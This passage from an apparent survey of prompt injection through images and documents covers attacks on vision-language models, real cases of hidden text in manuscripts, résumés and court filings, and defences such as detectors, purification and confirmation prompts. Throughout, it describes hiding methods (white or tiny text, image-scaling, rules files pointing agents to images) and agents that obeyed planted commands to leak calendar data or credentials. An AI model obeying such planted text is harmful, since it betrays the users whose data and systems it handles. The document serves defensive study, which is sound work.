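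When the command was in an image, the same block left the model almost as obedient as before, so the command must have reached other positions before the language model began its work. This could only have happened in the vision encoder, whose own attention heads let each patch use information from patches elsewhere on the page. By the time a patch of blank margin reaches the language model as a visual token, its numbers may also contain information about the command.

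Liu and colleagues confirmed this by blocking the command's tokens and replacing all the page's other tokens with those from a second page. When the second page had no command, the model stopped following the original one. When the second page had a command naming the other code, the model gave exactly the same answers as it did for that page. The pixels outside the command were identical on both pages, so the information about the code could only have reached the replacement tokens through the vision encoder.

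If a defence hides a suspicious region's tokens after the vision encoder has processed the page, the model would probably still receive the command from the surrounding tokens. The application would need to paint over the region before encoding the page, or discard every token from the page. Discarding every token did not harm ordinary answers in this experiment, probably because the evidence was on other pages, but the clerk's invoice has only one page, so the model would lose the whole invoice.

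How far a command spreads may depend on the model, and Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen. InternVL divides large pages into tiles, which could confine a command to its own tile until the language model combines the tiles. The Qwen results also don't explain why models follow commands given as text more readily than commands in images, since a command that reaches tokens all over the page might be expected to have more influence.

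### Suppressing written words in CLIP

Defending against text in images is easier inside CLIP, because CLIP reduces an image to one vector. Its encoder builds this vector at an extra position called the class token, which collects information from the image patches. A defence can try to stop information about written words from reaching the class token.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that the class token contains little information about written words in the early layers and a great deal in the second half of the model. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked attention heads by how much of their attention to the image went to that area. They switched heads off in order of rank, keeping each one off only if this reduced the effect of misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full point. At most 10.1%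 of a model's heads stayed off.

They also moved these heads' attention away from the patches, which made misleading words less effective, and towards the patches, which made the words more effective. This is better evidence of the heads' role than switching them off.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled images. They broke each head's output into many simpler features and looked at the images that activated each one. A feature probably represented a kind of object if its images resembled one another, or text if they had little in common except writing. The researchers then suppressed the heads dominated by text features, either always or only when a head's output was stronger than it usually is for images without text.

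The table gives their average accuracy for five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Text heads always suppressed | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text heads suppressed when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

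Some losses in accuracy were larger than the averages. Permanent suppression lowered one model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 points, while the selective version lowered it by 0.4. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports success against misleading words by adjusting features instead of whole heads.

The small losses on ordinary photographs don't measure how much worse the models read text, because those tests cover object recognition. Hufe and colleagues accept weaker reading and recommend their models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it.

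The Dyslexify paper notes that the defence may not carry over to vision-language models such as LLaVA, which use the tokens for individual image patches alongside the class token or instead of it. Dyslexify does not change those patch tokens, so written words can still reach the language model through them.

They also didn't test an adaptive attack, which they say isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to choose written words. But an attacker could try different words, sizes and positions on the defended model without gradients. Against the selective defence, the attacker could look for text that misleads CLIP without making any head unusually active.

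## Demonstrations on products and hidden text found in real documents

Researchers can't look inside most commercial products, so they test them by attacking them. A successful demonstration proves that a product can fail, but the researchers choose the setup and often publish only the attempts that worked. Hidden text in a document that someone really submitted proves that people try these attacks in practice, even if no software ever read the text. Neither kind of evidence shows how often anyone is harmed.

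### A calendar leaked through a resized image

In August 2025, Trail of Bits gave an ordinary-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. The software shrank the image, which made hidden instructions readable. Gemini followed them and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's e-mail address.

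The attack depended on the default configuration for Zapier's connection to Gemini CLI, which sets an option called "trust" to "True" and so approves every action without asking the user. A confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the calendar data from being sent out. Gemini CLI also showed no preview, so the user never saw the version of the image that the model received.

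The researchers also got image-scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web interface, its programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (a Google product for developers) and Genspark, an AI product from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the image at full size, so a user who checked it would have seen nothing wrong.

Trail of Bits doesn't report how many attempts it made on any of these products. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* lists the same products but describes no test of its own, so it isn't independent confirmation.

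### Faint text in a browser screenshot

Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, has an AI assistant that can act on websites for the user. Users can also take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025), Chaikin and Sahib reported that the assistant followed commands written in faint light blue on a yellow background. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

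Blue contributes about 7% of luminance in the contrast formula given earlier. Two pale colours can therefore look almost equally bright even if their blue values differ widely, but software can still measure that difference. Chaikin and Sahib describe the text as nearly invisible but do not report testing this with people.

They suspect that Comet used OCR, but they couldn't check because its code isn't public. Whether it did matters because, as described earlier, a model may be far more likely to follow a command in an OCR transcript than in the original image.

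The researchers told Perplexity about the problem on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. Their timeline doesn't list a reply or a fix.

Another browser, Fellou, somewhat resisted hidden instructions but was vulnerable to visible ones. Even when a user only asked it to open a website, Fellou sent the page's text to its model, and an attacker's commands in that text could override the user's request. A filter for invisible text would have missed this attack.

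### Images in code repositories

In July 2026, the ASSET Research group demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack that starts with a pull request, a proposed change to a software project. Digital Trends' *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* names the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga. Their pull request included a PNG image and a file of rules for AI coding agents. The rules directed the agent to the image, which contained the harmful instructions.

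*Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (Malwarebytes, 2026) explains that a person reviewing a proposed code change may read the code but skip the image containing the hidden instructions. When a developer later gives an AI agent an ordinary task, the agent reads secret credentials and writes them, disguised, into the project's code.

The words in such an image don't have to be faint, because the attack relies on nobody opening the image. The rules file also gives the image authority that a picture would not normally have, since a coding agent may treat the project's rules as permission to follow the commands in it. Gemini similarly obeyed commands in page images because the user had given it permission.

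DCOD's *Ghostcommit* (2026) reports that the attack worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in two programming tools, Cursor and Antigravity, but that Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, refused to leak the credentials. DCOD concludes that resistance depends on the surrounding software and not on the model. The result suggests that the software matters, but because the model was the same in each tool, it doesn't show whether a different model would have resisted in Cursor.

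The security company DeepKeep (2026) announced a similar attack, InkJect, on 1 July. The attacker puts an image containing instructions in a public repository, and a model reads it when a developer refers to that repository. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the website's back end.

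DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. It says success rates varied between the models but doesn't give the rates. It disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its press release includes no reply from either.

DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems, and parts of its announcement are doubtful. The announcement cites white text on a white background as an example of text that the model can still read fully. In an image, pure white letters on a pure white background have the same pixel values as the background, so the letters must have been slightly off-white. The company also claims that little more than a single academic paper had addressed this kind of attack, although several teams had published experiments by then.

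According to DeepKeep, models obeyed attacks in images that they would have refused as text. In controlled comparisons, however, models generally followed planted commands more often when the commands were given as text. Both results could be right if DeepKeep tested products that filter text but not images before passing them to the model. We can't tell how strong DeepKeep's evidence is without knowing the number of attempts.

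### A false login screen in a legal research tool

Hidden text can cause harm even if the model never follows it as an instruction. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes a December 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor researchers on Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers. They hid text in a document and disguised it as a witness quotation. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, its answer included the attacker's web address, and a fake login screen appeared over the chat. Anything the user typed there went to the attacker.

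The attack only required Vincent to copy a quotation, which the user had asked for. The login screen probably appeared because the chat window loaded material from the attacker's address. Training the model to ignore planted commands might therefore not have helped. vLex, the company behind Vincent, fixed the flaw after PromptArmor disclosed it.

### Hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts

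In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the newspaper had. The manuscripts' authors had hidden the instructions using white text and microscopic type.

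Ten manuscripts contained hidden instructions for the model to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained detailed instructions, for example to praise the paper's novelty and rigour and to limit criticism to small points such as formatting.

The count of 18 is a minimum, as Lin points out, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Lin also takes the nearly identical wording in many manuscripts as a sign that authors copied it from one another. That is plausible, but searching for particular phrases will mostly find manuscripts that use them, so the wording may vary more than it does in this sample. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers.

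There is little evidence that these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a simple test of one of them, an instruction to write a positive review without any negatives. The model listed negatives anyway. It rated the paper very highly, but it also did so without the hidden text. In Lin's test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user asked for a negative review or critical comments.

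Lin cites research in which other planted text had a larger effect, raising review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. A weak result for one crude instruction therefore doesn't show that AI-assisted review is safe.

It isn't known whether any reviewer gave one of the 18 manuscripts to a model, though some reviewers clearly use models. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. AAAI, a large conference, has since added an official AI-generated review of every paper to the human reviews. Hidden text could therefore reach a model there without a reviewer breaking the rules, although the AI reviews don't include scores.

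### Planted text as a check on reviewers

Some authors said they had planted the text to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Elsevier bans AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. An author setting a real trap could instead ask the model to review a different paper. Teachers have used a similar method to catch students, hiding a request to include the words "Frankenstein" and "banana" in an essay. Praise is also a poor sign that a model wrote a review, because people write favourable reviews too.

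Lin classes the practice as a *questionable research practice*, a category for breaches less serious than fabrication or plagiarism. He doesn't claim to know the authors' motives, which may have ranged from careless copying to deliberate manipulation.

Lin does support traps set by journals. A hidden instruction could ask a model to replace some Latin letters in its review with Cyrillic letters that look the same, and the journal could then search for them. Lin calls this a definitive watermark, which is too strong. A reviewer who also types in Russian could use a Cyrillic letter by accident, and a reviewer whose software reads only page images would never trigger the trap. The instruction might also reach a blind reviewer whose screen reader reads the text layer aloud.

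### Hidden keywords in résumés

Job applications provide much better data on how common hidden text is. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and flagged 2,030 (1.03%) as containing hidden text intended to influence automated screening.

Their detector first looked for very small type, text close in colour to its background, and text that left almost no visible marks when software drew the page. GPT-5 then judged whether each passage was a deliberate attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a fragment left by a template. The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that 86.1% of the flagged résumés were genuine cases. If the same figure applies to the whole collection, the detector found genuine hidden text in about 0.9% of résumés.

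Zhang and colleagues describe their count as a conservative lower bound, but it both includes false alarms and omits genuine cases. They ran a second detector, which compared page images with extracted text, on 62,029 of the résumés. It found 41 genuine cases that the first had missed.

They also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. That result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or around 1,800 missed résumés. By comparison, the first detector caught an estimated 683 genuine cases in the same group, so the true share of résumés with hidden text could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

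Most of the flagged résumés hid lists of skills, invented experience or other content that a recruiter might search for, rather than instructions. This was true of 90.5% of the flagged résumés from a service that matches applicants with jobs, and 95.7% of those from employers' applicant-tracking systems. The remaining résumés, about 139 or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. Only these are indirect prompt injections in the sense used here, although Zhang and colleagues also apply the term to hidden keywords.

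Applicants may have good reason to hide keywords rather than instructions. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills, experience and education, then compares them with the job's requirements. A hidden list of programming languages fits the skills field, but an instruction to give the candidate full marks doesn't fit any field, so it may never reach a model that could follow it.

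The keyword trick also predates screening by language models. In the employers' systems, the share of flagged résumés was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but by then the rate in these systems was back in its old range. The number of flagged résumés in the matching service kept growing, however, because more people were applying.

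Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of getting caught caused the later fall. A change in which employers contributed résumés could also have affected the rate.

These figures show how many people tried to gain an advantage, not how many succeeded. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which adding self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them did this. The advantage collapsed when many did, as expected in a ranking, where one candidate can rise only if another falls.

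### Court filings

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion containing hidden instructions that told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. The instructions were in tiny white type, 3 points in size according to Koebler (2026) in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* and 4 points according to Mondaq.

Someone at the court noticed that the filing had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. White text is invisible on a white page but still takes up room, so it can leave a gap that a person can see.

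The court ordered the plaintiff to explain himself. He hid more text after an order that specifically warned against it, and again on the morning of the hearing. He said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke, but the judge, Walter Spader, didn't believe him. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of 6 August at length.

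The audit defence is weak here for the same reason it was weak for the manuscripts. An instruction to add an unusual word would have shown whether software was reading the filings, without asking it to take his side.

The court doesn't use AI to review filings, and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. He still imposed a sanction because he considered the attempt itself wrong. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the court that the other side has no chance to answer.

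Connecticut's recently adopted rule on AI in court required people to verify what AI tools produce, but it didn't cover instructions planted for someone else's tool. Spader therefore relied on the court's general authority over its own proceedings. He withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper. This is also an effective technical remedy, because paper has no text layer and white letters don't show up in print.

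In a case in Brazil two months earlier, two lawyers had put white text on a white background in a petition to a labour court in Parauapebas. The court's AI system, Galileu, detected the passage and, according to Mondaq, blocked it from reaching the model. The lawyers had to pay about $16,000, a tenth of the sum at stake.

Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* translates the hidden instruction, which told AI to respond to the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents. Responding to a petition and challenging its documents are normally tasks for the opposing party, so the lawyers may have been targeting the defendant's software rather than the court's. The defendant never responded and the plaintiff won by default, so the hidden text did not affect the result.

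### Why most of the finds were in the text layer

The hidden text in most of these documents depended on software that extracts stored text. The table compares what each document would have shown a system that received only page images.

| Find | How people hid the text | What page images would contain | Did an AI or screening system process it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 manuscripts | White letters or microscopic type | No trace of white letters, and probably illegible tiny type | Unknown |
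| 2,030 flagged résumés | Mostly background-coloured letters or very small type | Little or no legible text | They came from working recruitment systems, but the effect is unknown |
| Connecticut filing | Tiny white letters | A gap on the page | Not at the court |
| Brazilian petition | White letters on white | No trace | Yes, and it flagged the text |

One résumé that Zhang and colleagues reproduce contains an instruction in 1-point type. At 130 dots per inch, the resolution of the scanned invoice in the first section, its capitals would be little more than one pixel high, too small for any model to read from the page image. But a service that also extracts text from the PDF could still pass the instruction to the model.

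Lin and the résumé detectors checked only the text layer. Lin searched for words that a search engine had indexed, and the detectors checked text extracted from each file. Neither method would find an instruction that appears only when software shrinks a picture, or one in off-white letters inside a scanned image. The shortage of such finds is therefore weak evidence that nobody is trying to hide instructions in images this way.

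Spammers do hide text in images, as the moderation pictures described earlier show. They want people to read the words and software to miss them, the opposite of what the job applicants want.

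## Tests of input sanitisation and other defences

*Input sanitisation* means changing, filtering or rejecting input before a model reads it. A company can sanitise an incoming invoice twice, first as a file and then as a page image. If both checks miss hidden or adversarial text, the company can still limit what the model does with the text it reads.

### Comparing the stored text with the drawn page

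Most of the hidden text that researchers have found in real documents was in the text layer but not visible on the page. *PhantomLint* describes a tool that looks for this difference. The tool first checks each block of text for passages similar to a short list of phrases typical of planted instructions. If it finds one, it renders only that block's part of the page, runs OCR on it, and lists the stored words that OCR did not find. It raises an alarm if the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage.

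The tool draws only a small area because the same words may be legible elsewhere on the page, as in an article about prompt injection. It also enlarges each page to include text beyond its edges, and turns on every layer. Tesseract can read letters too faint for people to see, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR on them.

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files with an instruction hidden in one of nine ways | 26 | All caught |
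| Real documents with a hidden instruction | 113 | All caught |
| Real documents with a visible instruction | 6 | No alarms |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 | 3 alarms, all false |

The real documents were unusually easy for this tool to recognise because most came from web searches for phrases known from earlier cases, and several of those phrases are also on the tool's list. Catching all 113 is therefore good evidence that the comparison with the page works, but weak evidence that the tool would recognise unfamiliar wording.

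The tool is designed to find only instructions, not a hidden second account number or hidden keywords, which made up most of the hidden text in the résumés described earlier. It also checks only which words stored in the file are missing from the page, so it would not detect visible words stored in a misleading order.

The false-alarm rate on the conference papers was 0.092%. All three false alarms came from OCR errors near ordinary sentences that resembled planted instructions. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The papers' authors may have removed them from the final versions, or the tool may have missed them, so this test provides little evidence of how well the tool detects hidden instructions.

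On a 2021 laptop, the tool took 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the collection of real cases, where most documents were shorter. At 44 seconds each, checking 10,000 documents would take about five days.

### Looking for suspicious commands in the PDF

A detector can also examine the commands that place text on the page. *CrackedPDFs* uses 29,322 generated one-page PDFs, such as invoices, memos and forms, a third of which contain planted instructions. The hiding methods included placing the instructions off the page, leaving them undrawn, and making them white, faint or tiny.

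The main detector combines counts of features in the drawing commands, such as white text, undrawn text and text at off-page coordinates, with an analysis of the extracted words. On files not used in training, it caught 971 of 973 planted instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4.0%).

Each kind of evidence was much weaker alone. PromptGuard, a text classifier made by Meta, caught only 25% of the planted instructions from the extracted text. The researchers compared detectors by F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of alerts that are correct) and *recall* (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

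F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The combined detector scored 0.960, and the better of two detectors that used only the drawing commands scored 0.651.

Another text-only detector classified every file correctly, but the researchers don't count this as a success. Their generator had put fixed markers around each planted instruction, and the detector had learned to recognise markers of this kind, which a real attacker wouldn't include. The researchers removed the markers before training the combined detector.

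The average false-alarm rate combines very different rates for two kinds of harmless file. For each file with a planted instruction, the test set appears to include a clean original and a harmless variant designed as a closer match. On the injected files and their close matches alone, the detector was right 95.9% of the time, making about 80 errors in 1,946 files. Those errors include the two misses and nearly all the false alarms, so the false-alarm rate was about 8% on the close matches and close to zero on the clean originals.

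The detector was also unreliable on hiding methods it had not seen in training. When an instruction was spread across the text as an acrostic, the detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless match in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The study used files from a single generator and did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the defence.

Both methods have almost nothing to check in a scanned invoice. The PDF contains one command that displays a picture, and no suspicious text commands. Without a text layer, there are no stored words to compare with the page. If scanning software has added a transcript, it should match the page, including any planted instruction.

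### Re-encoding, blurring and purifying images

The upload size limit that Trail of Bits recommends, like the safer resampling methods described earlier, prevents attacks that depend on the system shrinking the image. It doesn't stop text or pixel changes that work at full size, and some users have to shrink large scans themselves before uploading them.

Defences against adversarial perturbations try to remove the computed changes and keep the picture. One method, *diffusion purification*, adds random noise to an image and then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean version. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested it and several alternatives against four kinds of attack that made models give the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B, with task scores measured on images without an attack.

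| Defence | Average attack success | Document questions | Chart questions | General picture questions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 93.3 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 2.0 s |
| Diffusion purification | 0% | 14.0 | 18.4 | 82.7 | 13.7 s |
| Hiding the 5% of visual tokens with most influence | 1.8% | 85.0 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 2.4 s |
| CARE | 0% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 s |
| AVERT | 0.6% | 92.6 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 4.3 s |

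Purification stopped every attack and barely affected the model's answers to general questions about pictures, but it made the model almost useless for documents. The generator has to separate fine detail that belongs in the image from detail that doesn't, and it erased small letters along with the perturbation. A company could therefore use purification on photographs of damaged goods, but not on invoices.

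An attack success rate of zero means little without a test of ordinary use, as the CARE results show. CARE removes a fixed set of patterns from the model's internal representation of every image. On this model, it removed so much information that neither attackers nor ordinary users got useful answers.

AVERT, the researchers' own method, works inside the model and leaves most answers unchanged. The model first answers normally. AVERT then compares the outputs of the model's attention heads with their usual outputs on clean images to find the most unusual patterns. It checks how much less probable the answer becomes without those patterns, and how probable the same answer would be if the user had asked something unrelated, such as a sum. An answer that depends heavily on the unusual patterns, or hardly at all on the question, is probably the attacker's. In that case, the model answers again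 without the patterns.

Stopping the attack doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a test of Qwen2-VL with two kinds of attack, the second attempt gave the user a satisfactory answer for 59.5% of the attacked images, compared with 73.9% after purification. AVERT also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that uses a commercial model over the internet can't add it.

The same researchers then attacked AVERT with full knowledge of how it works. They computed images designed to keep their effect after the unusual patterns were removed. These succeeded in 23 to 26% of attempts, compared with an average of 0.6% for the original attacks. A second version, also designed to avoid triggering AVERT's checks, succeeded in at most 15%. The researchers did not design attacks against purification, so the zero success rate against it applies only to attackers who had not prepared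 for that defence.

Simpler processing helps less but has smaller drawbacks. *MissClick* (2026) tested pixel attacks on models that decide where to click on a screen. Saving the screenshot as a JPEG at quality 75, or blurring it slightly, made the attacks much less successful. But JPEG compression also lowered one model's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%, and another's from 88.3% to 87.5%. *MissClick* notes that these results don't show how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

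None of these methods works well against legible words, because processing mild enough to keep the invoice readable also keeps a command written on it readable. Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose blur results appear earlier, also added random noise to their images of harmful requests. The attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points on each of the four models.

Processing can even help an attacker who uses words. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) added misleading text to real and AI-generated pictures to make two detectors confuse them. JPEG compression and shrinking made the attack more successful. The detectors also made errors on processed pictures without added text, so the processing probably erased the subtle visual evidence they needed but left the words readable.

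### Running OCR and filtering the text

An application can run OCR on an image and search the transcript for commands. If it finds one, it can reject the image or blur the suspicious region. The tool in *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of AI systems in wearable devices, uses a language model to score each piece of text that OCR finds, then blurs the pieces with high scores. This often cut attack success by more than 80%. It can also blur useful text by mistake, which could hide the payment terms on an invoice.

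Blurring all text in an image avoids having to decide which text is misleading. Hufe and colleagues found that this protected CLIP against misleading words better than their own method of switching off attention heads. Accuracy on pictures without added words changed by at most 0.3 points. But the application must run OCR on every image, and the method only suits tasks that don't involve reading.

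Text filters and image detectors catch different attacks. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, text detectors missed almost every malicious pop-up window, while GPT-4o recognised 75% from screenshots. Text detectors did better on another attack, which contained explicit instructions but blended into the design of the page.

Detectors that read screenshots can also be slow. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a large model with two simpler checks. One measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot, because injected pages in the study tended to be unusually smooth. The other inverts near-white areas to bring out faint letters, runs OCR, and looks for language that urges an action. Together the checks took 1.8 seconds per page and reached an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 14.5 seconds and 0.71 for GPT-4o. At either score, a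 user would see many missed attacks, many false alarms, or both.

All these filters fail if the scanner and the model receive different inputs. The scanner may receive the upload at full size while the model receives a smaller copy, or it may check the page image while the model also receives the text layer. Zhao and colleagues made images with hidden text that models reported only after the images were shrunk, so a scan of the original could miss words that reach the model. A scanner should check the final pixels and text that the application sends to the model. Even then, it may read them differently from the model, and some adversarial images contain no letters to detect.

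Asking a model to look for attacks before it carries out a task is not enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *BrowseSafe++* that some models recognised an injection when asked to detect it, but followed it when carrying out a task on the same page.

### When most alerts are false

As an illustration, suppose a company receives 10,000 documents and 1% of them contain an attack. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean documents. It flags 95 of the 100 affected documents and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 95 of the 293 alerts, or 32%, are correct. Five attacks get through.

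In general, if *p* is the share of documents affected, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The proportion of false alerts is much higher when attacks are rarer. About one in 1,400 of the résumés described earlier contained hidden instructions. At that rate, the same detector would produce about 7 correct alerts and 200 false ones in 10,000 documents. Staff who check about 30 alerts for each real attack may stop checking carefully.

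A low false-alarm rate is therefore especially valuable. PhantomLint would raise about 9 false alarms on the 9,900 clean documents if its 0.092% rate held for them. At the 4.0% rate in CrackedPDFs, there would be nearly 400.

Benchmarks can hide how many of a detector's alerts would be false in ordinary use, because they usually contain far more attacks than ordinary documents do. BrowseSafe++ has 38,675 pairs of web pages, each with one attacked page and one clean copy. Most of the injections came from real websites. The researchers, several of whom work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, also trained a small detector for screenshots. It has an F1 score of 93.32 out of 100 and a false-alarm rate of 6.08%, which together imply that it catches about 93% of attacks. On the benchmark, where half the pages contain an attack, 94% of its alerts are correct, but that would fall to 13%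 if only one page in 100 contained an attack.

General-purpose models in the same study often had higher false-alarm rates. GPT-5.5 flagged 19 to 21% of clean pages when it received them as text, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 to 15%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4 to 5%, but it missed more attacks.

Chen and colleagues' data collection gives a real example of rare attacks. Over a year, a classifier in a working browser agent had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added other pages that contained suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had three models vote twice on each remaining page. Only 58,036 of about 1.09 million pages received at least four of the six votes. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, at most about 11% of its flags were confirmed. Its true precision could be higher, because some real attacks may have received fewer than four votes.

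### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Let *s*(*a*, *d*) be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*. A test with a fixed attack *a*₀ measures *s*(*a*₀, *d*). An attacker who can choose among many attacks achieves

max over *a* of *s*(*a*, *d*),

which can't be lower than *s*(*a*₀, *d*) if *a*₀ is one of the choices. A low score against a fixed attack may therefore mean only that the researchers chose an attack that doesn't suit the defence.

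In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on commercial models. The user asked an ordinary question about a document image. The attacker could add text only to the image, and tried to make the model call a particular tool, such as one for sending messages, with exactly the details the attacker wanted. A system prompt instructed the model to use the tool only if the user's request required it.

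The researchers compared instructions written in the style of an earlier benchmark with instructions that a language model revised after seeing the target's answers. The revised instructions were a single line at the top of the page, and the search for them could use up to 1,600 attempts per image.

| Model | Fixed instructions | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% |
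| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% |

Claude Opus 4.7 would have looked immune in a test that used only the fixed instructions. The two columns also differ in the style of the instruction, so the search doesn't account for the whole increase on every model. Before any search, the new style raised success to 32% on Gemini but only to 4% on Claude and 6% on GPT-5.5, so almost all the increase on those two came during the search.

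Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. A real attacker also may not get 1,600 attempts with the same question and image. When the researchers moved the revised text to a different image and question, the success rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini.

The researchers then applied several defences to the images that they had designed for undefended models:

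| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: use tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add an OCR transcript without detected commands | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
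| Add a full OCR transcript labelled as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Halving the resolution almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still worked more than half the time on Gemini. The prompt about tools helped a lot on Gemini but hardly at all on GPT-5.5. A developer who changes models would need to repeat the tests. The paper gives no scores for ordinary questions with these defences in place, so it is unclear whether they make the models' answers to those questions worse.

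Filtering the transcript had a limited effect because the model still received the original image, with the command in it. The full transcript worked better than the filtered one, although it could contain the command as text. The repeated warnings around it probably helped. Transcripts are still not safe in general, because in the experiments described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B followed commands far more often when they appeared in a transcript than in an image.

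These defended rates also come from fixed attacks. The researchers didn't search for text that would work with a defence in place, and they warn that their results don't account for attackers who adapt. Such a search could make a large difference. In *BrowseSafe++*, injections that rarely worked when copied directly onto a page succeeded 79% of the time on average after a program revised them for each browser agent. That figure covers injections in web pages, not specifically text in images.

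An adaptive test also gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, since a longer or better search might find a stronger attack. For example, the attack on AVERT that took account of the whole defence did worse than a simpler one, and the researchers would have underestimated the risk if they had not also tried the simpler one.

### Previews, confirmation and limited permissions

The remaining defences limit the harm when a model reads a planted command and obeys it. They either let the user notice the command or block the requested action.

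Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the image that the model receives, which exposes words that appear only when the image is shrunk. For a PDF, the preview should also include the extracted text, because the model may receive both. A preview can't reveal an adversarial perturbation, and it helps with faint text only if the user can see that text.

A preview may help more with some models than with others. In one experiment in *Repeat-After-Me*, lowering the contrast of the planted line cut the attack's success rate from 47% to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker targeting Gemini could therefore use text that is much harder for a person to notice.

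Trail of Bits also recommends that text in an image never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval, a step missing from the Gemini CLI demonstration. The request should show the recipient and the data exactly as the software will send them. A summary written by the model could be misleading, because the planted command may have influenced it too.

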